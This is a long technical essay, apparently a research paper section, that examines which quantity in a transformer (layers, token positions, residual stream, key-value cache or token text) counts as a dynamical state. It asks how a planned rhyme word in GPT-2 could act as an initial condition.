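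Defenders of the proposal can reply that a system whose rule changes over time still has an initial condition. In Euler's method, the rate f(x, t) can depend on t as well as x, and Lu and colleagues use t to stand for the weights of each layer. *A Unified Perspective on the Dynamics of Deep Transformers* (2025) likewise lets the weights vary with depth and takes the input tokens as starting values. *Multi-Headed Transformer Architectures as Time-dependent Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) gives the weights their own equation, which one can solve in advance because the tokens don't affect it.

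A transformer's layers are the same for every text, so when two prompts lead to different probabilities, the difference must come from the starting states. Similarly, if someone shortens a pendulum's string on the same schedule in every run, differences between the runs still come from how the pendulum started.

But this rescues very little. One could even restore a single fixed rule by including the layer number in the state:

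(h, ℓ) → (h + F_ℓ(h), ℓ+1)

The same description fits any list of operations. If someone types 9 into a calculator programmed to take a square root, add three and halve the result, then 9 is the "initial condition". Calling it that is accurate, but it means only that the output depends on the input. A pendulum's starting state explains a lot because the rule is so simple, whereas most of the explanation for a transformer's output has to come from the learned sequence of layers.

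### Attention as input or as interaction

Whether the starting state explains even the differences between texts depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. Suppose the system is only the residual stream at the newline. In GPT-2 small, the vector that enters layer 1 there depends only on the token and its position, so it is the same for every 16-token prompt that ends in a newline, whether the line before ended in "fright" or "day". The initial condition therefore contributes nothing to the difference between the two prompts, which comes entirely from later input through attention. This one-position version fails both the first criterion (a complete state) and the third (little dependence on input).

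This matters for the experiments above, because both Sarfati and colleagues and Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) followed only the last token. Two chunks of *Walden* that end in the same token enter GPT-2's first layer with identical vectors at that position, so their trajectories separate only because the earlier words differ.

Alternatively, the system can include all the positions. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025) describes each token as a particle whose velocity depends on all the others. Attention is then an interaction between parts of the system, and nothing enters from outside once the pass has begun. This state is complete, because layer 7 computes its output from layer 6's output at all positions, and knowing what happened in layers 1 to 5 would add nothing. In a decoder-only model, the causal mask lets earlier positions affect later ones but not the reverse.

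The fifth criterion, that the system doesn't use its starting state again, is harder to apply. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) writes the residual stream at any layer as the initial vector plus everything the layers have added since, so later layers may still be able to read the initial vector. In this respect the stream differs from the pendulum. Quemy found some evidence of this persistence. He ranked his average trajectories by how closely they pointed in the overall average direction, and the rankings at the first and last layers had a correlation of 0.76, though this doesn't show that later layers use what persists.

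### A plan in the middle layers

If the state includes all positions, the initial condition of a forward pass is the set of prompt embeddings. These contain the words of the first line and their positions, but none of them stands for "night". If a probe finds "night" at the newline after layer 6, layers 1 to 6 produced the plan from the embeddings, so the plan is a point along the trajectory and not its start.

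Any state can serve as an initial condition, so we could instead start the trajectory at layer 6, where the state includes the plan. But at the newline, that trajectory would last only six more layers and end in probabilities for the next token, "and". The model doesn't output "night" until seven passes later.

A defender could point to the pass that produces "night". Suppose we run the prompt and the first seven words of the second line through the network together, which gives the same vectors as generating them one at a time. The joint state after layer 6 includes the newline activity and the vector at "the", the last word before the rhyme. In layers 7 to 12, attention can carry information from the newline to "the" and so affect the probability of "night". In this sense, the plan is part of a state from which the later layers produce the rhyme.

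However, that state also includes vectors for "and hoped that dawn would end the", which the model had not yet written when the plan first appeared. If time is counted in layers, the plan and these seven words exist at the same moment. An initial condition for writing the line would have to exist before the words, and the plan comes before them only in the order of token positions.

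## Token positions as the steps of a trajectory

If time is counted in token positions, the plan comes at the start of the trajectory, as an initial condition should, because the newline precedes every word of the second line. We pick a layer, say layer 6 of GPT-2 small, and follow the newest token's hidden state from one position to the next. The trajectory starts with h(16, 6) at the newline, continues with h(17, 6) at "and", and reaches h(23, 6) at "the", where the model predicts "night". Layer 6 has the same weights at every position, so this proposal also avoids the problem of a new rule at every step.

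It would work if each hidden state, together with the next token, determined the hidden state that follows.

### What the next hidden state depends on

At "and", layer 6 works with the vectors that layer 5 produced there and at all earlier positions, so its step has the form:

h(17, 6) = G(h(1, 5), h(2, 5), …, h(17, 5))

Here G stands for everything layer 6 does. The previous point on the supposed trajectory, h(16, 6), doesn't appear on the right-hand side. It can affect h(17, 6) only by changing which token the model outputs after the newline. We could include h(16, 5) in the state by tracking the vectors of all layers at the newest position, but the state would still lack the vectors from positions 1 to 15, which also appear on the right-hand side.

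A small example shows that the missing vectors can matter. Take a transformer with one layer and one attention head, leave out the MLP and the rescaling, and give it the texts "cat dog :" and "dog cat :". Suppose its keys depend only on position, with a key of 1 at the first position and 0 everywhere else. Its values depend only on the word: (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog" and (0, 0) for anything else. The colon has a query of 0, so it gives each of the three positions a weight of 1/3. Attention then adds the same vector at the colon whichever animal came first:

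1/3 · (1, 0) + 1/3 · (0, 1) + 1/3 · (0, 0) = (1/3, 1/3)

The colon's hidden state is therefore identical in the two texts before and after the layer, and so are the probabilities for the next token. If the next token is "first" in both cases, with a query of 5, its score is 5 for position 1 and 0 for the other three, which gives position 1 a weight of about 0.98. After "cat dog :" attention adds roughly (0.98, 0.01), and the model answers "cat". After "dog cat :" it adds roughly (0.01, 0.98), and the model answers "dog". The same hidden state and the same input led to different answers, so the hidden state is not a complete state. The two texts differ in the values stored at the first two positions, which a state consisting of the whole key-value cache would include.

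### Could one vector identify the whole text?

We chose the weights in this example by hand, and an exact tie is very unlikely in a trained model. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that different texts almost surely produce different last-token vectors. The weights that produce a tie form such a thin set that a random starting point has zero probability of landing in it, and training by gradient descent doesn't move the weights into it. They also compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no ties. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart, a thousand times the distance that would have counted as a tie.

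If the newline's vector is different for every possible text, it identifies the text, and the text determines everything the network will compute. Knowing the earlier history would then add nothing, so a single hidden state would technically be complete under the definition, as the proposal requires.

But such a state would need a very odd transition rule, one that recovers the entire text from the exact digits of one vector, adds the next token, runs the network on the result and returns the new vector. The network itself doesn't recover the text, because it uses the keys and values of earlier positions. Recovering the text from one vector is hard even for an outside observer. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm recovered 20-token prompts from GPT-2 small without error, but it used the hidden states at all positions. They leave efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work.

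If we replaced the newline's layer-6 vector with the one from a prompt whose first line ends in "day", the recover-and-rerun rule would predict that the model continues as if its prompt had contained that other line. But the real network would still have the keys and values for "fright" and the rest of the original line, so its continuation would depend on both lines. The proposal therefore fails the fourth criterion, that changing the state should change the later course as the rule predicts.

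The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, while computers round. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) shows that for some pairs of texts that differ only at the end, the last-token vectors in the final layer get closer as the texts get longer, until the difference is smaller than the computer's precision. Two texts sharing a last vector would not always make the hidden state incomplete, though. If two vocabulary entries had exactly the same embedding, swapping one for the other would leave the last vector and every key and value unchanged, so the two texts would have the same future.

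### Which activations later positions can reach

Attention reads only what the layer below produced, so information has to move up at least one layer each time it moves to a later position. *The Recurrent Transformer* (Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues, 2026) describes this as allowing essentially at most one interaction per layer between any pair of positions.

Imagine that each word takes the plan from the word before, updates it and passes it on. Starting from layer 6 at the newline, the plan would move through these vectors:

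h(16, 6) → h(17, 7) → h(18, 8) → h(19, 9) → h(20, 10) → h(21, 11) → h(22, 12)

The plan reaches the top layer at position 22 ("end"), one word before "the", where the model has to predict the rhyme. Larger models have more layers and could pass a plan from word to word for longer, but they would still run out of layers eventually. Layer 7 at "the" can instead read h(16, 6) directly from the newline, however many words lie in between.

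Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, argued that this is a serious weakness. In one test, an agent on a small grid took 100 random actions, each a step forward or a turn, and the model had to predict where the agent ended up. A person could do this by noting the agent's position and direction after every action. A transformer can store that note, but every update moves it up a layer. The ordinary transformer was right 68 percent of the time. Fan and colleagues also built a version that was right every time. In this version, all layers read a memory that combines the outputs of every layer at earlier positions, so results from the top layer can re-enter at the bottom.

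The more recent design by Oncescu and colleagues makes a smaller change: each layer computes the keys and values that later positions read from its own output instead of its input. This gives h(16, 6) a direct effect on h(17, 6), which the ordinary transformer lacks. Their 6-layer model with 300 million parameters predicted text slightly better than an ordinary 24-layer transformer of the same size (a loss of 2.86 against 2.892). Each position still reads from all the earlier ones, so one hidden state would not be a complete state in this design either.

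### A plan decoded from the last layer

Because of this upward movement, a probe can find a word in activity that no later position can read. If a probe finds "night" in the output of layer 12 at the newline, for example, that output can influence the rest of the line only through the choice of "and" over some other token. However accurate the probe is, the activity it found is therefore neither an initial condition from which the later words unfold nor a record that later positions can read.

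A plan decoded from the output of layer 12, the last layer, could still be a sign of an initial condition. Layer 12 computed that output from vectors in lower layers, and later positions can attend to those vectors, though not to the output itself. A researcher who decodes a plan from the last layer should therefore look for it in lower layers and intervene there.

A simple control experiment is to change the layer-12 output at the newline but force the model to write "and" anyway. The probabilities for every later word must then stay exactly the same. If the rest of the line changes when we don't force the token, the change must come from a different next word. Later positions can read a plan in the output of layer 11, but only in layer 12, when almost all of their own computation is over.

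### Does the network track a situation step by step?

A defender of the dynamical view could claim that only part of the hidden state evolves from one token position to the next. Someone following a card trick keeps track of where the cards are and updates this with every move. If a transformer did the same, it would compute its representation of the cards at each token position from the one at the previous position. That representation could be a dynamical state even though the full hidden state isn't.

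Li, Guo and Andreas tested this in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (ICML 2025). In their task, the model reads a sequence of 100 reshufflings of three or five objects and has to give the order of the objects after each one. Other tracking problems, including simulating many simple machines, can be converted into the five-object version. The researchers generated a million sequences and trained language models, mostly versions of Pythia-160M, on 90 percent of them.

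A transformer might use one of several methods to work out the order after a series of actions. In the step-by-step method, it works out the order after the first action, uses that to work out the order after the second, and so on, using one layer per action. Pythia-160M has 12 layers, so it could do this for only about a dozen actions.

A faster method relies on the fact that two reshufflings in a row are equivalent to a single one. If we swap the first two of three objects and then the last two, A B C becomes B A C and then B C A. Together, the swaps move the first object to the end, and we can work this out without knowing the starting order. In the **associative algorithm**, layer 1 combines each action with the one before it, layer 2 combines pairs into groups of four, and layer 3 combines those into groups of eight. Each layer doubles the group size, so seven layers are enough for 100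 actions.

The trained models showed signs of either this algorithm or a closely related one, the **parity-associative algorithm**, in which the early layers compute whether the total number of swaps is even or odd. This rules out half of the possible orders, and the model then finds the correct one among the rest by combining groups. The order of the training data alone could determine which algorithm a model learned.

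Li and colleagues used activation patching to tell the methods apart. They changed the first action in a sequence, which changed the model's final order, and then restored the original activations at one layer for all positions up to a certain point. If this brings back the original answer, those positions still held the information about the first action that the model needed. In the associative algorithm, this information moves further right with each layer, and the stretch to restore should roughly double in length each time. The results matched this pattern. Some models also had a region where restoring the activations recovered everything except whether the number of swaps was even or odd.

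Probes also showed that the share of positions with a decodable answer rose roughly exponentially from layer to layer. If the network worked step by step, each layer would solve about one more position, and the share would rise in a straight line. The attention patterns were consistent with this result. In some models they formed a tree in the later layers, and in others certain early heads attended mostly to actions that require an odd number of swaps. Li and colleagues found no evidence of the step-by-step method.

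They caution that these patterns are necessary but not sufficient for the algorithms, so the real mechanism may be more complicated. The models were also small and trained specifically for the task, and their accuracy dropped steeply on sequences not much longer than those in training. Li and colleagues report that the conference version includes preliminary evidence from instructions in ordinary English, such as "swap positions 2 and 3", but this is still far from tracking the characters in a novel.

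This helps explain the earlier result of Fan and colleagues. The number of layers limits how many updates a transformer can make in sequence, but it doesn't limit in the same way how many events the transformer can take into account. A model that writes out every intermediate order as text could also work step by step, but the steps would then pass through sampled tokens.

The algorithm matters for the proposed trajectory because it can produce states that look to a probe like successive updates, without each being computed from the one before. A probe might recover the order of the objects after 63 actions at position 63, and the order after 64 actions at position 64. These orders differ by exactly one reshuffling, as if the network had updated the first to get the second. In the idealized algorithm, however, the network computes the order at position 64 by combining the effect of actions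 1 to 32, which it finds at position 32, with the effect of actions 33 to 64, without using the order at position 63.

### Beliefs that follow a rule

An earlier result looks more like evidence for a trajectory. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on strings from hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a token with each move. One of their introductory examples repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is randomly 0 or 1. Someone who starts reading in the middle doesn't know which part comes next. But if they see two 1s in a row, the second must be the random token, because a 0 always precedes the fixed 1, so the next token will be 0.

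The probabilities that an observer assigns to the hidden states form a belief state. Writing the belief as a list of probabilities b, we can update it after each token x by Bayes' rule:

b(new) = b · T(x) / (sum of the entries of b · T(x))

The matrix T(x) contains the probability of moving from each hidden state to each other one while emitting x. The belief and its updates form a dynamical system in the full sense because the belief is a complete state for predicting the process, the tokens are inputs, and the same rule applies at every step.

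In a process with three hidden states, a belief is a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs form a fractal. Shai and colleagues found that a linear map from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream reproduced this fractal. A map fitted to 20 percent of the data also worked on the other 80 percent. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which text, the pattern collapsed into the middle of the triangle, so the fitting alone had not produced the fractal.

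A second process produces two random bits followed by a third that shows whether they differ. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which lead to the same probabilities for the next token. The beliefs were not linearly readable from any single layer, but they were from all the layers together. The last layer only has to encode the next-token probabilities, so it can lose distinctions that will matter later. For this process, following one layer from position to position would miss part of the belief as well as part of the network's own state.

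Shai and colleagues point out that they did not test whether the network uses these beliefs to carry out Bayesian updates. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined how a one-layer transformer produces them. They found that attention approximately computes:

belief = starting belief + correction from token 1 + … + correction from the current token

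Each correction is the change that one token would make on its own, with the others unknown. The weights on earlier tokens depended very little on which tokens they were, and in one model they shrank by a factor of 0.55 with each position further back. The sum of these corrections differs from the correct belief because it ignores interactions between the tokens, but the MLP then brought it close to the correct geometry.

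So the network computed each belief from the tokens rather than from the belief at the previous position. It had just one layer, where attention can read only embeddings, so it could hardly have used earlier beliefs. Deeper models could pass beliefs along for a few positions, and the experiment doesn't rule out that they do.

### The state of the model's world and the state of the model

An automaton is an abstract machine that reads symbols one at a time and changes its state after each one. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) defines a shortcut as a way to replace many sequential updates with one pass through far fewer parallel layers. It proves that shortcuts exist for a very wide range of automata with finitely many states, and its experiments show that ordinary training can find them.

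*What Do Language Models Model?* (Klein, 2025) describes a simple automaton that goes to state A whenever it reads 0 and to state B whenever it reads 1. Its state depends only on the symbol it has just read, so one can work out the states for a whole sequence all at once or in any order. Klein proposes that language models do something similar on a larger scale, emulating an automaton that could have produced text like their training data and using shortcuts to calculate the states it would pass through.

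Klein's proposal is speculative, and he archived this paper as a draft that he says he isn't entirely happy with. The proposal is also too easy to satisfy for texts of limited length because, as Klein acknowledges, some automaton will always work, even if it needs a state for every possible text. The more interesting claim is that a much smaller automaton is enough, and so far the evidence for that comes from artificial tasks.

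But the argument depends on a distinction that applies to all these experiments, between the automaton that the network emulates and the network that emulates it. The same distinction applies to a pendulum and a spreadsheet. For small swings from rest, the angle at time t is approximately:

θ(t) = θ(0) · cos(t · √(g/L))

Suppose a spreadsheet uses this formula, and the matching one for angular velocity, to fill in one row per second. Each row gives a complete state of the pendulum, and applying the pendulum's transition rule to any row gives the next. Yet the spreadsheet calculates each row from the release angle and the time, so overwriting row 9 doesn't affect row 10, while changing the release angle changes every row. The release angle is an initial condition for the pendulum, but for the spreadsheet it is a stored record used to calculate every row.

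The plan for a rhyme could work the same way. A probe might find "night" at the newline and at every later word, along with the number of words left before the rhyme. The decoded values would form an orderly path from the newline to the rhyme, but that path could arise whether the model copied the plan from each word to the next or retrieved it from the newline at every word.

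## The key-value cache as the state

A single hidden state leaves out the keys and values of earlier tokens, which the network reads at every step. The key-value cache, the third candidate in the table, includes all of them. It also has the strongest formal support, because Pakniyat proves that the cache is a state in the control-theoretic sense.

### The proposition and its proof

Let X(n) be the cache after the network has processed n tokens, meaning the keys and values of every layer and head at positions 1 to n. GPT-2 small caches 18,432 numbers per token, so X(16), the cache for the 16-token couplet prompt, contains 294,912 numbers.

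Pakniyat first proves that adding a token to the end of the text does not change the vectors at earlier positions. The proof goes layer by layer. Before layer 1, the new token only adds a row to the list of vectors. Within a layer, only attention could carry information from the new token to earlier positions, but the causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, and the exponential of minus infinity is zero. The new token therefore does not affect the layer's outputs at earlier positions, and the same argument applies to the next layer.

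The second step is to show that the network can process a new token w using only w and the cache. In layer 1, the embedding of w and the stored keys and values are enough to compute everything about w that layer 2 needs, and so on up to layer 12, whose output gives the scores for the next token. In symbols:

X(n+1) = φ(X(n), w)

z(n+1) = η(X(n), w)

Here φ adds the new keys and values to the cache, and η produces the logits z. Both functions use the same weights at every step. The cache therefore meets the first two criteria, a complete state and a single transition rule, while neither the layers nor the token positions meet both.

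But w appears in both equations. After the pass over the prompt, X(16) is the same whether the sampling routine draws "and" or "but". If sampling happens outside the system, w is an input and the cache alone is the state. If sampling is part of the system, the complete state also includes the token that the network hasn't processed yet. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (Oomerjee, Fountas et al., 2025) describes the state just before sampling, and so pairs the cache with the final vector at the newest position.

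### Is the cache minimal?

Pakniyat calls the cache a "minimal sufficient statistic" of past inputs. Every complete state is sufficient, but a state is minimal only if it keeps nothing irrelevant to the future, so that two histories with exactly the same future get the same summary. Pakniyat proves that the cache is sufficient but doesn't consider whether a smaller summary would also be sufficient.

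In GPT-2 small, the state could be smaller than the key-value cache. For each token, a layer computes the key and value vectors from the single vector that enters it, so one could store that vector's 768 numbers instead of the 1,536 in the key and value, and recompute those when needed. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. The recomputed keys and values matched the stored ones exactly, except for the keys in the sliding-window layers of Gemma 3 4B, which attend only to a window of recent tokens and number each token's position within that window.

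Qasim and colleagues go further and propose storing one vector per token for all layers together, which they say reduces Gemma's storage from 136 to 5 kilobytes per token. Their proof doesn't support this proposal. Layer 9's keys, for example, are computed from the vector that enters layer 9. To get that vector from a lower layer's vector, the software has to rerun the layers in between with the earlier tokens available. Storing a vector for every layer would take about 170 kilobytes per token in Gemma, more than the cache itself takes, because Gemma's keys and values are together shorter than the vector they come from.

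Qasim and colleagues also ran a model on "What is the capital of Australia?" and on a question about France, then replaced the second run's residual stream at one layer with the first run's. Whichever layer they chose, the model answered "Canberra" with exactly the same probabilities as in the unaltered first run. They conclude that the residual stream is a complete state at every depth. This is true for the next token, but later tokens would also depend on keys and values from the layers below the replacement, which would still come from the question about France. A state for a whole line of verse therefore has to cover every layer.

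Oomerjee and colleagues raise a different doubt about minimality, based on information rather than storage. A text's cache contains the cache of each of its prefixes. After the first line of the couplet, the cache therefore still holds everything the network needed to predict "sense" after "a sudden", although "sense" has already been written. Oomerjee and colleagues derive bounds that they argue show next-token training encourages the cache to keep such leftover information. But Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different texts almost surely produce different hidden states even in an untrained network. The cache therefore presumably identifies the text before training starts, in which case training can't add information about it. Training can change how easily later layers use each detail, but the bounds don't measure this.

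The same proof might justify calling the cache a "minimal" summary of the text, though not the smallest one. If no two texts ever lead to exactly the same probabilities for everything that follows, a minimal summary has to distinguish every text from every other, and the cache does. The text itself also does this, in far less space. Sixteen tokens fit into 32 bytes, while their cache needs about 590,000 bytes at two bytes per number.

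### The cache or the text?

For a fixed model, the text determines the cache. The cache also almost surely determines the text, since *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) confirms that GPT-2 meets the conditions of Nikolaou and colleagues' proof. In GPT-2, the keys and values of layer 1 depend only on the token and its position, so one could recover the text by comparing each stored entry with those that the 50,257 vocabulary tokens would produce at that position and picking the match.

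The fourth candidate, the token string, is therefore also a complete state. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (2025) describes stacking past outputs into a state as a standard way in control theory to turn a model that predicts from those outputs into a state-space model. Frazzoli's delayed phone line had this kind of state. Pakniyat separately proves that the text within the context window forms a Markov chain, so the probabilities for the next text depend only on the present text.

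The cache can be rebuilt from the text. If the software loses the cache after the model has written "and hoped that", it can run the network over the text again, recover the same keys and values, and continue the line as it would have. Qasim and colleagues had each of their six models generate 30 tokens by greedy decoding, once with a cache and once recomputing everything from the text for each new token. The outputs were identical, and recomputing took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long. On real hardware, the recomputed values may not match exactly because rounding errors depend on the order of operations, but engineers still rely on this method. *Rethinking KV Cache Eviction for Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) describes a system that frees an early stretch of the cache to save memory and recomputes it from the stored tokens when a later request needs it.

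If the software loses the text but keeps the cache and the unprocessed token, generation continues unchanged, because the network never reads a processed token again. So although the software can rebuild a deleted cache from the text, this doesn't show that the text, rather than the cache, is the real state.

We can distinguish the text from the cache as the state by editing one and leaving the other alone. Suppose we replace the cached keys and values at the newline with those from a prompt whose first line ends in "day". The network uses the replaced entries from then on, so two runs can have the same text but continue differently. The text is then no longer a complete state, though the cache still is. If we instead change "fright" to "day" in the stored text, later tokens are unaffected until the software is forced to recompute the cache, because the text affects them only through the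 cache.

Editing the cache is rarely equivalent to changing the text, because the edited cache almost never matches one that another prompt would produce. In this example, the entries at "fright" come from one first line and the newline's entries from another, and no single text would produce both. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves a similar result for steering, where researchers add a fixed vector to the residual stream at every position to change a model's behavior. The steered activations almost surely match those of no prompt, because there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length and each produces one point in a continuous space, so a shifted point nearly always misses all of them. Even if a researcher chooses the vector so that the activation at one position matches another prompt's, the activations at the next position almost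 surely differ.

Planned words give a good reason to treat the cache, rather than the text, as the state. The text up to the start of the second line doesn't contain the planned word, "night". If the text is the state, the network computes the plan from the state, and no change to the state alters only the plan. In the cache, a plan can have a location, such as the keys and values of certain layers at the newline, and a researcher can alter it there.

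This preference depends on the software. A program without a cache would run the same model over the whole text at every step and write the same line. An edit during one pass would be gone by the next unless the researcher repeated it, so the text would remain that program's complete state even under this kind of editing. The cache is therefore the state of a program that runs the model in a particular way, since the weights alone don't determine what the state is.

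### When the software drops old entries

For the cache and the text to be equivalent, the whole text must also still be available. Long texts eventually exceed the context window or memory, and software handles this in two ways that have different consequences.

Pakniyat's model drops the first token when GPT-2 small reaches token 1,025, and every other token moves down one position. Since GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position, this shift changes the keys and values throughout the cache, and the software has to recompute them from the remaining text. The new cache is no longer the old one plus an entry, so φ doesn't describe this step.

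Other systems drop entries from the cache and keep the rest as they are. *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the software scores each token's importance and keeps only the highest-scoring tokens, up to a fixed limit. Suppose it drops "fright" and keeps the newline. The newline's keys and values in layer 1 depend only on the newline itself, but from layer 2 upward they come from vectors that had already drawn on "fright" through attention. Running the network over the shortened text would give the newline different upper-layer entries, perhaps without any trace of the sound the second line has to match.

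So the shortened cache is a complete state, together with the importance scores if they depend on past attention, but the shortened text is not. The original text would also be enough if every deletion were repeated at the right moment. The serving system in *Rethinking KV Cache Eviction for Agentic LLM Serving* accordingly reuses later entries only while the tokens before them are the same as when the network computed those entries, even if the cache for those earlier tokens is gone.

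Krishnamurthy writes that the newest hidden state depends only on the tokens within the window, but also that information about older tokens persists in the hidden states of those that remain. These claims can't both be true of the same program. The first describes software that cuts the text and recomputes, and the second software that keeps old cache entries. In the second case, information can move forward by up to one window per layer. If each of 12 layers reads the last 1,000 tokens, a word could in principle still have an effect nearly 12,000 tokens later.

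A cache with missing entries therefore behaves more like a pendulum than a full cache does. A pendulum keeps swinging after the person who pushed it leaves. Similarly, the effect of "fright" on the newline can persist after "fright" is gone from the cache, and a plan stored at the newline could still guide the second line.

In practice, dropping cache entries usually changes the output. Qasim and colleagues compared five methods of choosing which entries to keep, using contexts of 512 tokens. Even with three quarters of the entries kept, the output matched the full cache's output on only 6 to 28 percent of tokens. This measure is strict, because one different token early on can change all the later ones, and the models tested were small. Still, the results give no reason to think that large parts of a full cache have no effect on the output.

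### A state that retains its own past

*Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models* (2026) considers the full cache as a state but notes that its dimension grows with every token, while the framework requires a fixed size. Krishnamurthy says that the cache compresses the conversation into a fixed-length representation, but by his own formula the cache's memory use grows in proportion to the text. The vector that attention computes from the cache does have a fixed length.

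Our definition of a state doesn't require a fixed size. We could give the cache one on paper by reserving 1,024 empty slots and filling one per token, but the number of full slots would still only go up. The cache therefore never returns to an earlier state, even if the model writes the same line over and over, unlike a frictionless pendulum, which returns to the same angle and velocity with every swing. This means that concepts such as a resting point or a cycle, which neuroscientists use to describe the activity of neural populations, can apply only to some part or summary of the cache.

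More importantly for planned words, the network never overwrites an entry. When it has processed "the", the last word before the rhyme, the cache X(23) consists of the starting state X(16), unchanged since the newline, and the entries of seven more tokens. The fifth criterion requires the network to move on from this starting state, but the design of a transformer doesn't ensure that it will. Each new token can attend to the newline as easily as to the word before, and whether it does depends on what the attention heads have learned.

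Oomerjee and colleagues built a model that overwrites its entries. They add a smaller transformer, the Cache Processor, to a trained language model. Whenever the model writes a newline, the processor rewrites the keys and values of the line just finished. At each layer, it also rewrites those of the 32 earlier tokens that line attended to most. When it rewrites one token's entries, it can use those of all the other tokens being rewritten, including later ones. Entries at earlier positions can therefore change after later tokens arrive, so the first half of Pakniyat's proof fails. The cache is still a complete state, but the transition rule now includes the rewriting, and recovering the cache from the text requires repeating every rewrite.

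To test the design, Oomerjee and colleagues trained existing language models on 128,000 mathematics examples for one epoch (a single pass through the data). They then froze each model and trained only the processor for another epoch, to make the next step of a solution easier to predict. The table shows some of the results as the percentage of questions answered correctly. GSM8K and SVAMP contain arithmetic word problems, MATH contains harder problems, and LogiQA contains logic questions.

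| Model | Benchmark | Without processor | With processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | SVAMP | 38.0 | 44.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GSM8K | 29.8 | 33.0 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | MATH | 26.7 | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GSM8K | 46.8 | 51.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | LogiQA | 22.1 | 20.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 70.3 | 71.9 |

The processor also did better in most of the other comparisons, although it often did worse on a set of Chinese exam questions. The models with a processor had received an extra epoch of training, so Oomerjee and colleagues ran a second comparison on Llama 3.2 1B with equal numbers of epochs. The processor still usually did better on GSM8K, SVAMP and LogiQA, but ordinary training tended to do better on MATH.

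Oomerjee and colleagues attribute the gains to the removal of details that the model no longer needs, but the evidence for this is thin. The processor adds parameters and computation, which could help on their own. It changed the values noticeably and the keys hardly at all, so it mostly altered what the cache entries contain, not how attention finds them. The researchers could not measure how much information about the text this removed, and the theorem they cite implies only that rewriting the entries can't add any.

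The design nevertheless shows what it takes for a transformer to discard part of its past. After a rewrite, the model can no longer access the original entries. But this would not tell us how the model writes a couplet. The processor would rewrite the entries at the newline, before the second line begins, and they would then stay unchanged until the next newline. Any plan stored in them would be available at every word of the second line, as in an ordinary transformer.

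### Why a complete state isn't enough

Pakniyat describes the cache as "a perpetually renewing initial condition". This is correct if the unprocessed token is added to the cache. X(16) is then an initial condition for everything after the newline, X(17) for everything after "and", and so on. But any complete state of a system is an initial condition for what follows it, so the description does not by itself support the initial-condition account of planned words.

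The proof also works for any weights, because it relies only on the causal mask and the fact that the other operations treat each position separately. It therefore holds for a GPT-2 small with random weights, which doesn't plan anything, and for a trained model that picks its rhyme only at the last word. In both cases the cache at the newline is a complete state, and the second line is generated from it under a fixed rule. So we can't use the proposition to determine whether a model has a plan, let alone what the plan does.

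The thermostat's state was also complete, even though its dial setting worked as a stored record. In a transformer, the newline's keys and values can affect the rhyme in two ways. Attention at "and" or "hoped" may read them, which influences the words the model chooses and the keys and values stored at those positions. Those words, keys and values then lead to "night" without the newline being read again. Alternatively, attention at "the" may read the newline directly. The function φ includes both possibilities, so Pakniyat's proof is consistent with the view that the plan is a stored record.

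The same objection applies to the motor cortex, since its complete state, if anyone could record it, would also trivially be an initial condition. But neuroscientists based their case on predictions that could have failed, which Churchland and colleagues, and later Meirhaeghe and colleagues, tested. To make a comparable claim about a transformer, researchers have to identify which part of the cache carries the plan and when the rest of the line stops depending on it. If the effect of the newline has already passed into later entries and words, replacing the newline's keys and values just before the network processes "the" should not change the rhyme.

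## Sampled tokens as feedback, and how long the starting point matters

The cache and the unprocessed token together form a complete state, but the network doesn't produce the next state alone because something else has to pick the next token. Depending on what picks it, generation either runs on its own from a starting point or receives a new input at every step.

### Input or part of the rule?

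Greedy decoding is the simplest case. When the cache is X(n), the unprocessed token is number n+1, which we can call w(n+1). One step then consists of:

X(n+1) = φ(X(n), w(n+1))

w(n+2) = the highest-scoring token in η(X(n), w(n+1))

The right-hand sides of the equations depend only on the current cache and token. The system is therefore autonomous, meaning it receives no outside input, and the prompt determines the entire second line of the couplet.

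Random sampling adds a random number r between 0 and 1. In Krishnamurthy's toy example, the probabilities were 0.659 for "cat", 0.242 for "ball" and 0.099 for "car". The software can lay these end to end, so that "cat" covers the range from 0 to 0.659, "ball" the range from 0.659 to 0.901 and "car" the rest. If r is 0.7, the next token is "ball". We can treat r as an input or as noise in the transition rule. If r comes from a pseudorandom generator, we can also add the generator's memory to the state, which makes the system deterministic again.

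However we classify r, it supplies information that the cache doesn't contain. For these three probabilities, it supplies about 1.2 bits per token on average, and under greedy decoding it supplies none. The more the second line depends on random numbers, the less the starting state determines it. Jan K points out in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, that details of a story that would be settled in advance in real life, such as a character's intentions, may be settled only as the model samples the text.

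Jan K also suggests running the same prompt with different random seeds to see the range of outcomes. If 95 of 100 second lines sampled from the same cache ended in "night" while the earlier words varied, the starting state would control the rhyme despite the noise. But this wouldn't show how it does so, because a stored record that the model keeps reading could bring the line back to "night" after an unexpected word.

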